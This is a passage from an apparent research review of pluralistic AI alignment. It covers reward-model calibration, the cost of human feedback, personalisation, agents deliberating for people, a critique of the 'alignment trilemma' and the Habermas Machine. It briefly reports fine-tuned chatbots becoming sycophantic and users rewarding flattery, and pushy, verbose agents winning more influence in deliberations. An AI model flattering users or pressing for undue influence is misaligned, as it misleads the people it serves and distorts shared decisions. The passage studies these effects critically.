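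In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post that summarises this work, one participant argued that initial training on text doesn't avoid the bound, because the model must at some stage receive the bits needed to resolve the same ambiguity about what people want. Another accepted this but replied that 30 trillion tokens of text already supply about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. This reply doesn't refute the theorem, which counts bits however easy they are to obtain, but it weakens the practical conclusion, since a model can learn much of what people value from existing text and only the rest requires new questions.

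### Who bears the approximation error

On the whole, a developer can get close to fairness with modest computation, although closeness is usually measured as an average over the whole population. For example, exact calibration is NP-hard, but 25 functions are enough to come within about ten percentage points of it. Verifying that a list is exactly in the core is also hard, but a swap search finds a proportional list. Some problems are hard even to approximate, such as measuring a list's distance from the core.

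Suppose the developer can afford only two reward functions for the question about assisted dying. The best-calibrated pair gives the ranking of group X a weight of 51 per cent and that of group Y a weight of 49 per cent. Its mean squared error is 0.012, which looks small. All of the error falls on the comparison of B with C, where the set implies that everyone prefers B, although the 19 per cent of users in group Z prefer C. If the system picks a function at random and gives its favourite answer, the groups fare as follows:

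| Group | Average value with all three rankings | Average value with the best two |
|---|---|---|
| X (51% of users) | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| Y (30%) | 0.395 | 0.490 |
| Z (19%) | 0.125 | 0.049 |

Groups X and Y gain from the approximation, but group Z loses three-fifths of its already low utility. Average utility rises from 0.57 to 0.64, so a developer who monitored only calibration error and average utility would see no sign of group Z's loss.

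The same thing can happen when the town uses its quick heuristic to pick budget statements, because the residents left over tend to hold views with few supporters.

Choosing functions by drawing people at random, as in the proof about small sets, gives everyone the same chance of being drawn, but small groups can still go unrepresented. A group that makes up 19 per cent of users has a 43 per cent chance of being missed in four draws and a 0.5 per cent chance in 25. A group that makes up 1 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of being missed in 25 draws. Including such a group with 99 per cent certainty would take 459 draws, about 18 times as many as it takes to keep the average error at 0.01.

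## Scalability across people, groups and languages

Each reward function a developer adds takes raters' time, computation or both, which limits how far the set can be extended to include small groups, such as a group of 1 per cent. Scalability depends on how fast these requirements grow and on what the developer gives up to keep them manageable.

### Four quantities that grow

A developer can consult more people, distinguish more groups and languages, train and run more models, and cover more topics as opinion changes. The human judgements this requires multiply:

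$$\text{judgements} = \text{people per group} \times \text{groups} \times \text{questions} \times \text{rounds of updating}.$$

Suppose a developer wants to know how 50 separate groups rate one answer to each of 200 contested questions, with an error below 0.05. This takes about 1,500 people per group, or 75,000 in total. At thirty seconds a rating, they would work a combined 125,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues paid the raters for their Community Alignment dataset $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so one round would cost between $3.5 million and $11 million. A large AI company could afford that, but recruiting the raters would be harder, since Community Alignment had only about a twentieth as many. Repeating the survey a year later would cost the same again.

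Developers often limit how many people they need by asking each person for more judgements and collecting only one opinion per prompt. Four public datasets illustrate this. Three are PRISM, Community Alignment and HH, an early dataset from Anthropic. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) created the fourth by having language models write comparisons from people's answers to a survey.

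| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 500,000, written by AI |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Comparisons per person | about 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) | about 250 (average) |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 1 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% | 0% |

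HH does not record which rater made which comparison, so nobody can use it to sort raters into groups. Having one rater per prompt also hides disagreement. Halpern and colleagues had to discard most of the comparisons in one of the datasets they used for pairwise calibration, because each had only one labeller.

More raters don't help if the replies they compare are too alike. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach Llama models to favour traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values, using prompts from PRISM. When the candidate replies were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. When one model wrote four deliberately different replies at once, which takes little extra effort, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results,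 so the experiment shows that models could learn these values from the data but doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models.

Each extra group needs its own sample, and the number of groups multiplies when a developer combines attributes. PLURAL includes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education. These attributes make 24 combinations, with an average of about four respondents per combination in each country. The sample can represent a country reasonably well, but it includes too few people to establish what a group such as older women with little schooling thinks.

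Extra languages require translators, raters and tests of the automatic graders, and developers tend to drop these languages early. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries but wrote almost entirely in English, and over 40 per cent of them were in the United States or Britain. Agarwal and colleagues kept PLURAL in English to separate differences in values from differences in language. This also saves money, but it leaves open whether a model would express the same values in Japanese or Shona. The team also wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge its models, but the recruitment platform had too few participants there.

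LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that conflicts of value, gaps in information and imbalances of power all grow as models become more general and reach more kinds of people. The argument is conceptual, and LaCroix does not measure how fast these problems grow.

The computation and storage needed to train and keep models grow with the number of separate models, while the computation needed for a reply grows with the number of models that run to produce it. A small calibrated set of models need not grow with the population. Separate models for each person are usually the first option to be ruled out. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, so individual copies for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would take 19 billion gigabytes. If everyone shared one model and differed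 only in ten stored numbers, those numbers would take about 48 gigabytes in total.

Covering more topics requires new judgements, and changes in opinion make old judgements obsolete. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956 and aligned it to their own values. If people still used it as widely as they use today's models, it would hold back moral change. Freedman expects developers to postpone or skip updates if realignment costs too much, so models would probably fall behind current opinion.

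Freedman's proposal is to learn a few shared reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ once and describe each person $n$ by $K$ weights:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, v_k.$$

When opinions change, the developer recruits new people and fits only the weights of their personal reward models. Earlier work suggests that ten comparisons per person may be enough. A jury of these models ranks the candidate replies and chooses one by instant runoff. Unlike Borda, instant runoff gives the same result when somebody adds a near-duplicate reply.

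The demonstration used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so it doesn't show how well ten comparisons capture a real change of mind. The new participants also answer questions from the original dataset, and the shared functions stay fixed. If people begin to disagree about something the original data did not cover, new weights cannot represent that disagreement.

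### What each saving costs

| Way of saving | What the developer avoids | Goal that suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| One model steered by prompts | Further training | Steerable fairness, for groups the model knows poorly |
| A small set of models | One model per group | Fairness to small groups |
| Community modules attached to a base model | Retraining the base model | Scalability, because more models run for each reply |
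| Personal models | Deciding which groups to distinguish | Accuracy, if the model learns to flatter |
| AI-generated feedback | Most work by human raters | Preference accuracy |
| Inferring a group's views from the model | Most human labels | Preference accuracy, for groups that appear rarely in training text |

Prompts look like the cheapest option because they require no training, but the model has to process the description of the user again with every reply. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared this cost with the alternatives. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

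- an ordinary version;
- one with a prompt about the user;
- one that the researchers had fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings;
- one that they had fine-tuned with a personal component learned from that user's own ratings.

Participants preferred both fine-tuned versions to the other two, although the prompted version used 38 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) when answering. The personal version had only a small advantage over the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from a single shared model, which is good for scalability. But the median person supplied only 19 comparisons to PRISM, and more data per person might have increased the personal version's advantage.

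Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, so flattery may explain part of the improvement in the models' ratings. Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects could be harmful.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) keeps one large model and attaches small models for particular communities. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and what happens next depends on the kind of pluralism:

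- for an overview (Overton), the large model summarises all the comments;
- for a stated perspective (steerable), it picks the comment that fits best and answers on that basis;
- to match a population (distributional), it answers once for each comment, and the system averages the answer probabilities, weighting them by each community's size.

The method leaves the large model unchanged, so it works with commercial models whose answer probabilities are available. The modules raised ChatGPT's match with the most common survey answers of American groups from 53 to 56 per cent, while simply asking it for diverse perspectives lowered the match to 49 per cent.

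A developer can also fill a gap by adding a module, without retraining everything else. Adding one for African cultures or one for Asian cultures reduced the distance from survey answers in those regions by 6.7 and 5.2 per cent respectively, while the match elsewhere held steady. These improvements are modest, and a community's view may not reach the user even if it has a module, since the large model's answers reflected only 51 per cent of the modules' comments on average.

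Six 7-billion-parameter modules add 42 billion parameters to the system. This is about three times the size of a 13-billion-parameter model, but only about a tenth the size of a 400-billion-parameter one. Each module needs a large body of text by or about its community, so people who write little online are again the hardest to include. Modules trained on partisan media could repeat its errors, but none of the six tests measured factual accuracy.

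### Feedback without people

The comparisons in PLURAL come from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. For each respondent in the sample, a language model turned survey answers into a realistic request and two replies, one of which the person should prefer. A second step expanded the replies to the usual length of a chatbot's answer.

The generated comparisons kept some of the information in the survey answers. A simple classifier identified a respondent's country, out of five, with 89 per cent accuracy from the survey answers and 78 per cent from the comparisons. Training a Llama model on the comparisons brought it up to 27.7 per cent closer to a country's cultural profile than strong alternatives did. The profiles came from a separate study of managers. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators judged the trained models' replies more typical of their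 country's values. They did not say which replies they personally preferred, and they saw only the prompts on which the models differed most.

Half a million comparisons that a model writes from 2,000 questionnaires contain no additional human opinions. If a country's opinion is evenly split, an estimate from 100 respondents has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many comparisons the model writes from their answers.

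AI can also stand in for human raters. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real people, but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did. Compared with real users, they also raised different topics, resembled each other more, and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Simulated feedback may therefore be good enough to show which model is more popular overall, but it is a poor way to learn what a minority wants.

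Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, try to use what a model has already learned about each group. Their method guesses a group's answers to a set of questions, then revises the guesses until each is as predictable as possible from the others. The guesses then serve as examples in the prompt for new questions, where they worked about as well as human labels. With them, the model predicted the group's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time in international surveys (71.2 with human labels) and 81.9 per cent in American ones (81.0). Guesses that were equally accurate but less consistent with one another did about eight points worse on both.

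The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and performance for Brazil fell. Independents hold varied combinations of views, so searching for the most coherent set of answers may be the wrong way to describe them. The survey scores also count only the most common answer in a group, so a model can score well without reflecting the views of a large minority. Mahbub and colleagues recommend using human labels on the questions where the model is least certain about a group. This generalised better than using the same number of labels on arbitrary questions.

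### Agents that speak for individuals

An AI agent can also join a discussion on a person's behalf, so someone with twenty minutes to spare could have a say in many decisions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a system in which an agent interviews a person and then deliberates with four other agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

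The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions among simulated people about rules for swarms of AI agents, but the participants agreed too easily. Participants found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore switched the topic to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

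They ran 5,947 of these deliberations and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured a person's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one that person wanted. Similarity is 100 minus the total variation distance between the two budgets, in percentage points.

An agent gained influence by writing more, being less cooperative, stating preferences as numbers or speaking later in the round. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent used logical arguments or personal stories made no significant difference.

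A repeat with 6,000 deliberations among Gemini models gives the size of these effects. The figures for message length and cooperativeness assume that the average effect holds across the whole range tested:

| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
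| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

The advantage of having a wordy agent rather than a terse one is therefore more than half as large as the advantage of being represented at all. In a meeting of five people, the others would notice somebody talking too much and could object. When agents hold thousands of discussions, the people they represent are absent, and anyone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better model, has the same advantage in every discussion. Unequal influence is thus a drawback of scaling up. If everyone responds by asking for longer messages, the advantages may cancel out, but computing costs will still rise.

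A developer could randomise the speaking order, limit message length and give everyone the same model. Cooperativeness is harder to regulate, because some people reasonably have firmer views than others. Discussion size is another constraint. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 words and read everyone's messages, together they would read 50 million words per round. In groups of five, they would read only 250,000, but somebody would then have to combine 200 budgets.

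In a preregistered study, 746 Americans tried three processes and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10. They gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent in their place, and 6.1 to being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a questionnaire after each process, sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the fairness gap. The satisfaction figure was lower on other measures, at about 58 per cent when participants compared the processes directly and 40 per cent for ratings made during the process.

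Participants who took part in person talked to four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a meeting of citizens. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, half preferred it and half preferred agents.

The fairness score measures how fair participants thought the procedure was, for example whether it "upheld ethical and moral standards", not whether the resulting budget was fair. A participant might be happy with the procedure without knowing that a wordier agent had changed how the money was divided. People also liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves, when their agents were less cooperative. This suggests that users would choose pushy agents, although 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

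### Personalisation and public debate

Personalised answers avoid this contest for influence, because nobody has to accept a common result. In the earlier example of assisted dying, a model could give group X answer A, group Y answer B and group Z answer C. Average utility would be $0.51 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.5 = 0.905$, higher than the 0.854 from showing everyone B and C together. Personalisation would also take little compute at inference, since a few stored numbers per user can replace a long description in every prompt.

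But this calculation counts only how much users like their own answers. Members of group X would read the case for a broad law without seeing why others want strict safeguards, yet the law would apply to everyone. Kirk and colleagues found sycophancy, but this is only indirect evidence for the earlier warning that personalised conversations harden people's views, because the pooled model raises the same concern. The short conversations in their study also could not show whether personalisation divides a society.

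The personal version in that experiment also learned a generic user as a default for people whose preferences it did not know, and somebody still has to decide whose ratings shape that default. Participants also preferred methods that asked what they wanted over methods that inferred it from demographics or past chats, which gives some support to letting users choose a perspective openly.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, offer a theoretical argument in favour of personalisation. Several AI providers, each with its own aims, commit to how their models will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves her best and decides what to do. The main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. A provider's aims must separate into one term per user, $F_{j,i}(a_i, y)$, which depends only on user $i$'s action $a_i$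 and the state of the world $y$. Each user's utility must also be approximately a weighted sum of these terms across providers:

$$u_i(a_i, y) \approx \sum_j w_{j,i}\, F_{j,i}(a_i, y) + c_i, \qquad w_{j,i} \ge 0.$$

No single company has to want what the user wants, but her interests must be a mixture of different companies' aims.

If this holds exactly and providers can personalise their models, then in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing its policy alone) each user does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that used only the information those providers share. If a user were doing worse, any of the providers could offer her that model without affecting other users. Because her utility is a mixture of the providers' aims, at least one of them would gain by doing so, so this would not be an equilibrium.

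The guarantee can fail when each provider must offer everyone the same model. Suppose there are two users and ten equally likely states of the world. Each user gets 0.9 for acting correctly and 0.1 for doing nothing. Without information she does nothing, because a guess yields 0.09 on average. One provider gains 1/3 if the first user acts correctly and 2/3 if the second does nothing, and the other provider has the same payoffs with the users swapped. Both providers know the true state. If either reveals it, both users act correctly and that provider gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, so both stay silent and each user gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. With personalisation, each provider could inform one user without informing the other.

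A common model can still serve everyone if the same way of conversing is best for all users and Strong Market Alignment holds, which requires each relevant provider's aims to be a positive mixture of the users' utilities. Collina and colleagues tested the weak and strong versions of market alignment using opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The weak version held approximately, while errors for the strong one were about 40 per cent larger. The test used the opinions that models express, which may differ from what their owners want.

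The theorem also assumes that users know which model serves them best, whereas people in the PRISM-X experiment rewarded flattery. It further assumes that each user's utility depends only on her own action and the state of the world, so if every voter received useful, personalised advice on assisted dying, the market would count as a success under the theorem even if no voter ever read an opponent's argument.

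## The argument that the goals cannot all be met

Most of the conflicts described so far involve two goals and one method, such as the loss to small groups when a developer uses only two reward functions. In November 2025, Sahoo, Chadha, Jain and Chaudhary argued more broadly that no system trained by RLHF can represent diverse human values, stay tractable and be robust at the same time. They call this the alignment trilemma. If they are right, developers can stop searching for a method that meets all three goals and decide which one to sacrifice.

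Other researchers use the same name for different ideas. *The Alignment Trilemma* proposes that conflicts between direct alignment, capability preservation and "meta-alignment" cause cycles of drift. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the name to three questions about any training method: whether it improves its stated objective, whether that objective reflects the real target, and whether the gains last under new conditions. The paper presents these as an engineering checklist and explicitly says they are not an impossibility result, since one method may improve on all three.

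### Three definitions and a bound

In simplified notation, let $V_h(\pi)$ be the value that person $h$ places on what policy $\pi$ does, and let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the system's estimate of the average value across the population. The system is $\varepsilon$-representative if

$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Tractability has its usual meaning, and the size of the problem includes the number of features that describe a request's context, such as the user's language or purpose. A system is $\delta$-robust if the value of its output stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$, even when an adversary alters the input or conditions change.

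Sahoo and colleagues claim that for a global population, a system with $\varepsilon \le 0.01$ and $\delta \le 0.001$ needs at least on the order of

$$2^{d}$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context. If each dimension is a yes-or-no feature, every added feature doubles the cost. They put the total at between $10^{16}$ and $10^{51}$ operations. A developer can therefore keep only two of the goals:

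| Goals kept | Goal given up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness and robustness | Tractability | Training takes too much computation |
| Representativeness and tractability | Robustness | Attacks or unfamiliar conditions can break the model |
| Tractability and robustness | Representativeness | The model mostly reflects the majority |

They place current systems in the last row. They also suggest ways to relax each goal: aiming for a core set of values instead of everyone's full range, defending only against plausible attacks, or accepting very high resource demands where the stakes justify them. This would be reasonable engineering advice even if the theorem were false.

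### A bland reply that passes every test

Representativeness, as defined, measures how well the system estimates an average across the whole population. This is a form of preference accuracy, and it doesn't measure how well the system treats anyone. In the earlier example of assisted dying, answer A has an average value of 0.51 but is worthless to 49 per cent of users. A system that always gave answer A and estimated its value at 0.51 would be perfectly representative. None of the three definitions includes fairness or factual accuracy, so even a complete proof would not establish that either conflicts with tractability.

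A developer could fix this by requiring an accurate estimate for every group. This would also make better sense of the claim that true global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples. At 38,000 ratings per group, that many samples would be enough to measure about 260 to 2,600 groups separately. But the number of samples needed would grow in proportion to the number of groups, so the growth would still be polynomial.

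The claim also has a simple counterexample, in which a nearly useless model can meet all three definitions. Suppose a model answers every prompt with the same sentence, which advises the user to consult several reliable sources. The model is representative because the developer can estimate its average value by asking randomly chosen people to rate the sentence as a reply to randomly chosen prompts. It is tractable because it stores only one sentence. An attacker who alters the prompt can't change the reply but could lower its value, since the sentence is worth less to somebody asking how to stop heavy bleeding than to somebody asking about tariffs. The model is still robust if values run from 0 to 1 and the minimum is either just below the lowest value anyone gives the sentence, or 0 with scores of exactly 0 counting as passing.

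Raising the minimum excludes the bland reply but can make the goal impossible because people disagree. On assisted dying, no mixture of answers A, B and C gives all three groups an average value above 0.42. If the minimum were 0.5 for each group, no policy could reach it with any amount of computation, even with only one context. For a trilemma about computation, the minimum would have to be high enough to require a useful model and low enough that some model could meet it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't specify when representativeness, tractability or robustness is sufficient in practice.

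The symbol $\delta$ causes further confusion because it stands both for the probability of drawing a misleading sample and for the probability that the model's value falls below the minimum. These two probabilities affect the required sample size differently. Reducing the chance of a misleading sample from 0.1 to 0.001 requires only about 2.5 times as many ratings, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. Testing for rarer failures increases the sample size much faster. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails on fewer than one random prompt in ten, a developer needs 29 successes in a row, but for one in a thousand the number is about 3,000. Even 3,000 successes may be weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

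### Where the exponential comes from

The trilemma seems to make large and diverse populations the obstacle, but the bound is linear in the number of people. It multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{people} \times \text{perturbations} \times \text{contexts}.$$

Perturbations are the ways an adversary might alter an input. Doubling their number, or the number of people, doubles the computation required, which is polynomial growth. Random sampling also removes most of the dependence on the number of people. The computation grows exponentially only because $d$ yes-or-no features can combine into $2^d$ contexts, and Sahoo and colleagues assume the system must deal with each one separately.

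The estimates of $10^{16}$ and $10^{51}$ operations differ by a factor of $10^{35}$. If the number of features alone explained this gap, the higher estimate would include about 116 more features. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many features matter and whether every combination of them has to be handled.

A task with many possible inputs doesn't necessarily take much work. There are about $10^{16}$ pairs of eight-digit numbers, and a pocket calculator can add any of them because one rule covers every pair. Human values don't follow a rule as simple as addition, but to prove that alignment takes exponential work, one would have to show that no compact rule approximates them closely enough.

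### Sketches and unmeasured figures

Sahoo and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove the bound, but their preprint contains only proof sketches. They call it a position paper, and in the limitations section they refer to "complexity sketches" whose worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. Yet in the attached checklist, they answered "yes" when asked whether every theoretical result came with a complete and correct proof.

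The missing step is important. Multiplying people, perturbations and contexts gives the cost of one exhaustive procedure, whereas a lower bound has to rule out every cheaper one. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a short working paper, illustrates how such a proof can work. Gaikwad imagines two worlds in which people's true preferences differ on a share $\alpha$ of contexts. Feedback on those contexts leans towards the better answer in one world and towards the worse answer in the other, by a margin $\varepsilon$ either side of an even chance. After too few comparisons, the feedback from both worlds looks much the same, so any learner risks choosing the policy suited to the wrong one. If that mistake costs $\gamma$, then after $n$ comparisons every learner has an expected loss, in at least one of the worlds, of at least

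$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

This guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially as the developer collects more comparisons, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If 5 per cent of contexts are affected and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the loss falls from 25 per cent of $\gamma$ with no comparisons to 0.4 per cent after 1,000. If the developer can also tell which contexts are affected, about 4,600 draws are enough to reduce the actual loss to 1 per cent of $\gamma$.

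Gaikwad also proves a three-way conflict that does not depend on computing power. Suppose three goals each have a different best answer on a share $\alpha_S$ of prompts, and any other answer causes a loss of at least $m$ on that goal. One answer can be best for only one of the goals, so the combined loss is at least $\alpha_S m$, and the loss on at least one goal must be at least a third of that. If the best answers differ on 3 per cent of prompts and $m$ is 0.2, the loss on at least one goal is at least 0.002, averaged over all prompts. A perfect score on every goal is therefore impossible when the best answers differ, but the guaranteed loss may be small.

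The trilemma's figures for present systems have a similar weakness. Sahoo and colleagues write that current systems have around 1,000 samples and a representativeness error of about 0.3, but concede that they offer no empirical validation of where current models fall. The two figures are also inconsistent if the samples are random, because by Hoeffding's inequality a random sample of 1,000 people would almost always give an error below about 0.06. An error of 0.3 would have to come mainly from choosing unrepresentative raters. This may well happen, but nobody can infer the size of the resulting error from the number of samples.

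It is also unclear what counts as a sample. The abstract gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 samples for current systems, but Anthropic's early HH dataset has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people, and neither number falls within that range.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer the trilemma as a single explanation for sycophancy, amplified bias and the collapse of diverse preferences into one. Simpler mechanisms can explain these problems regardless of the number of contexts. A weak training penalty exaggerates the majority's preference even with two answers and one context, and raters who reward agreement encourage sycophancy.

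A stronger case for a conflict between robustness and tractability might start from verification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites proofs that it is NP-hard to decide whether some neural networks satisfy an alignment property on every input. Großmann uses these proofs to argue against any general procedure for certifying alignment, but notes that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The bland model, for instance, is easy to check. The difficulty of certifying robustness also doesn't make it unattainable, because a model can be robust even if nobody can prove it.

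### A repaired argument

The trilemma still contains a serious concern, which a more careful argument can express:

1. To treat every group fairly in every context, a developer must know how each of $G$ groups values the model's answer in each of $C$ contexts, to within $\varepsilon$.
2. Learning one group's average value in one context takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ judgements.
3. Judgements from one group or context reveal nothing about any other.
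4. The $d$ features that matter combine into $C = 2^d$ contexts.

The number of judgements then grows in proportion to

$$\frac{G \times 2^d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The conclusion follows from the premises because every combination of group and context needs its own survey. Unlike the original trilemma, this argument concerns fairness, preference accuracy and tractability. It doesn't depend on there being an adversary or on a particular training method.

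Nayebi's proof of a lower bound on reaching agreement has a similar structure. It gives each objective its own block of integers, which the participants must use to estimate a sum. The blocks don't overlap, so the work each objective requires adds to the total.

The table applies the repaired argument to 100 groups, with 1,500 judgements for each group in each context (enough for an error below 0.05). The last column assumes instead that a group's judgement depends on a weighted sum of the features and of pairs of features. It counts the weights a developer would have to learn for each group, including one constant:

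| Yes-or-no features | Contexts | Judgements if nothing carries over | Weights per group if features combine only in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 154 million | 56 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 157 billion | 211 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 161 trillion | 466 |

Each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have to supply about 130 judgements if there were 20 features, and about 134,000 if there were 30. If the features combine only in pairs, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so learning the weights is a polynomial problem.

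Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, makes this contrast precise for yes-or-no questions. Qiu measures the flexibility of a set of possible policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which those policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. Judgements on randomly chosen questions from randomly chosen people then reveal, to within $\varepsilon$, how often each policy agrees with the population, provided the number of judgements is at least

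$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}\left(\log \mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the chance of a misleading sample. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, which may be infinite. If a policy can answer independently in each of the contexts created by 30 features, the VC dimension is about 1.1 billion. If the policy depends only on single features and pairs of features, the VC dimension is 466.

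Qiu's bound covers average agreement across people and questions, so a policy can satisfy it and still be wrong about a small group or a rare context. The bound therefore doesn't refute the repaired argument, which requires accuracy for every group in every context. But it shows that the disagreement is about the third premise, because a large population requires exponential resources only if its judgements lack a simpler pattern.

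### Whether learning carries over

Several theorems assume the opposite. *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen and Wang, 2024) assumes that different tasks depend on the same small set of underlying features. Once a model has learned those features from earlier tasks, the data it needs for a new task grow only linearly with the number of features. If ten features were enough to describe preferences about both medical and political answers, a model that had learned them from ratings of one kind of answer would need far fewer ratings of the other.

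*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to groups and trains for the worst-served one. Its data requirement includes a term that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, plus the data needed to identify which group is worst served, so protecting minorities still takes additional data when features are shared. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reduces the data needed for individuals, but it assumes that their preferences are diverse enough to reveal the shared features and that those features are essentially unique. The shared features could miss a concern that only one community has. The repaired argument rules out the transfer that these theorems assume, so the theorems can't establish whether it happens.

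Experiments give some evidence against the premise that nothing learned from one question or person carries over to others. Jo's survey training partly carried over to new questions, and in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, pooled ratings achieved most of the benefit of personal ones. But the benefits are uneven, since the method Mahbub and colleagues used to infer groups' opinions brought no significant gain for some countries.

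To test this directly, researchers could train a model on many groups, leave one out, and then count how many judgements from that group the model needs to reach a given error. If it needs 1,500 judgements for a twenty-first country, as it did for the first, the third premise holds for that country. If it needs 100, most of the learning has carried over. Researchers could also leave out languages, topics or combinations of features, such as questions about assisted dying from religious users who work in medicine. They would have to report the error for each group and context, because a low average could hide where transfer fails. They should also check whether data from other groups makes a model worse, as can happen when the data replaces a minority's view with the majority's.

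The most likely result is between the two extremes. Groups that resemble those already in the data may need few extra judgements, while groups with distinctive values and little written text may need nearly a full survey of their own. The work of collecting judgements would then multiply for the groups that developers already find hardest to include, even if it stayed manageable for most users.

### An excuse for neglect

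Sahoo and colleagues worry that developers might cite the impossibility claim to excuse biased systems or inadequate alignment work. They also fear that high computing costs could concentrate AI development in wealthy companies and shut out universities, start-ups and researchers in poorer countries. They stress that current systems have "vast room for improvement" before they reach any theoretical limit, and recommend putting money into underrepresented populations before making small improvements for the majority.

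They propose that developers disclose their estimated error for each demographic group, the attacks against which they have certified their models, and how they divide their alignment budget. Disclosure would be useful whether or not the trilemma is true, and measured estimates of each group's error would replace the figure of 0.3. A developer whose raters all come from one country could begin to broaden its sample without performing $2^d$ operations, by recruiting raters from a second country.

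## Systems that mediate public deliberation

Several systems ask people to write their own views, rather than rate model answers prepared for them, and then use a language model to turn those views into a common text. That text may be one statement for the whole group, a short list of statements that gives opposing groups a share of the space, or a set of principles for training a chatbot.

### The Habermas Machine

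Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a single statement. Its name refers to the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

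1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to select the best candidates. The participants then rank these themselves.
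5. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write and select new statements, the participants rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

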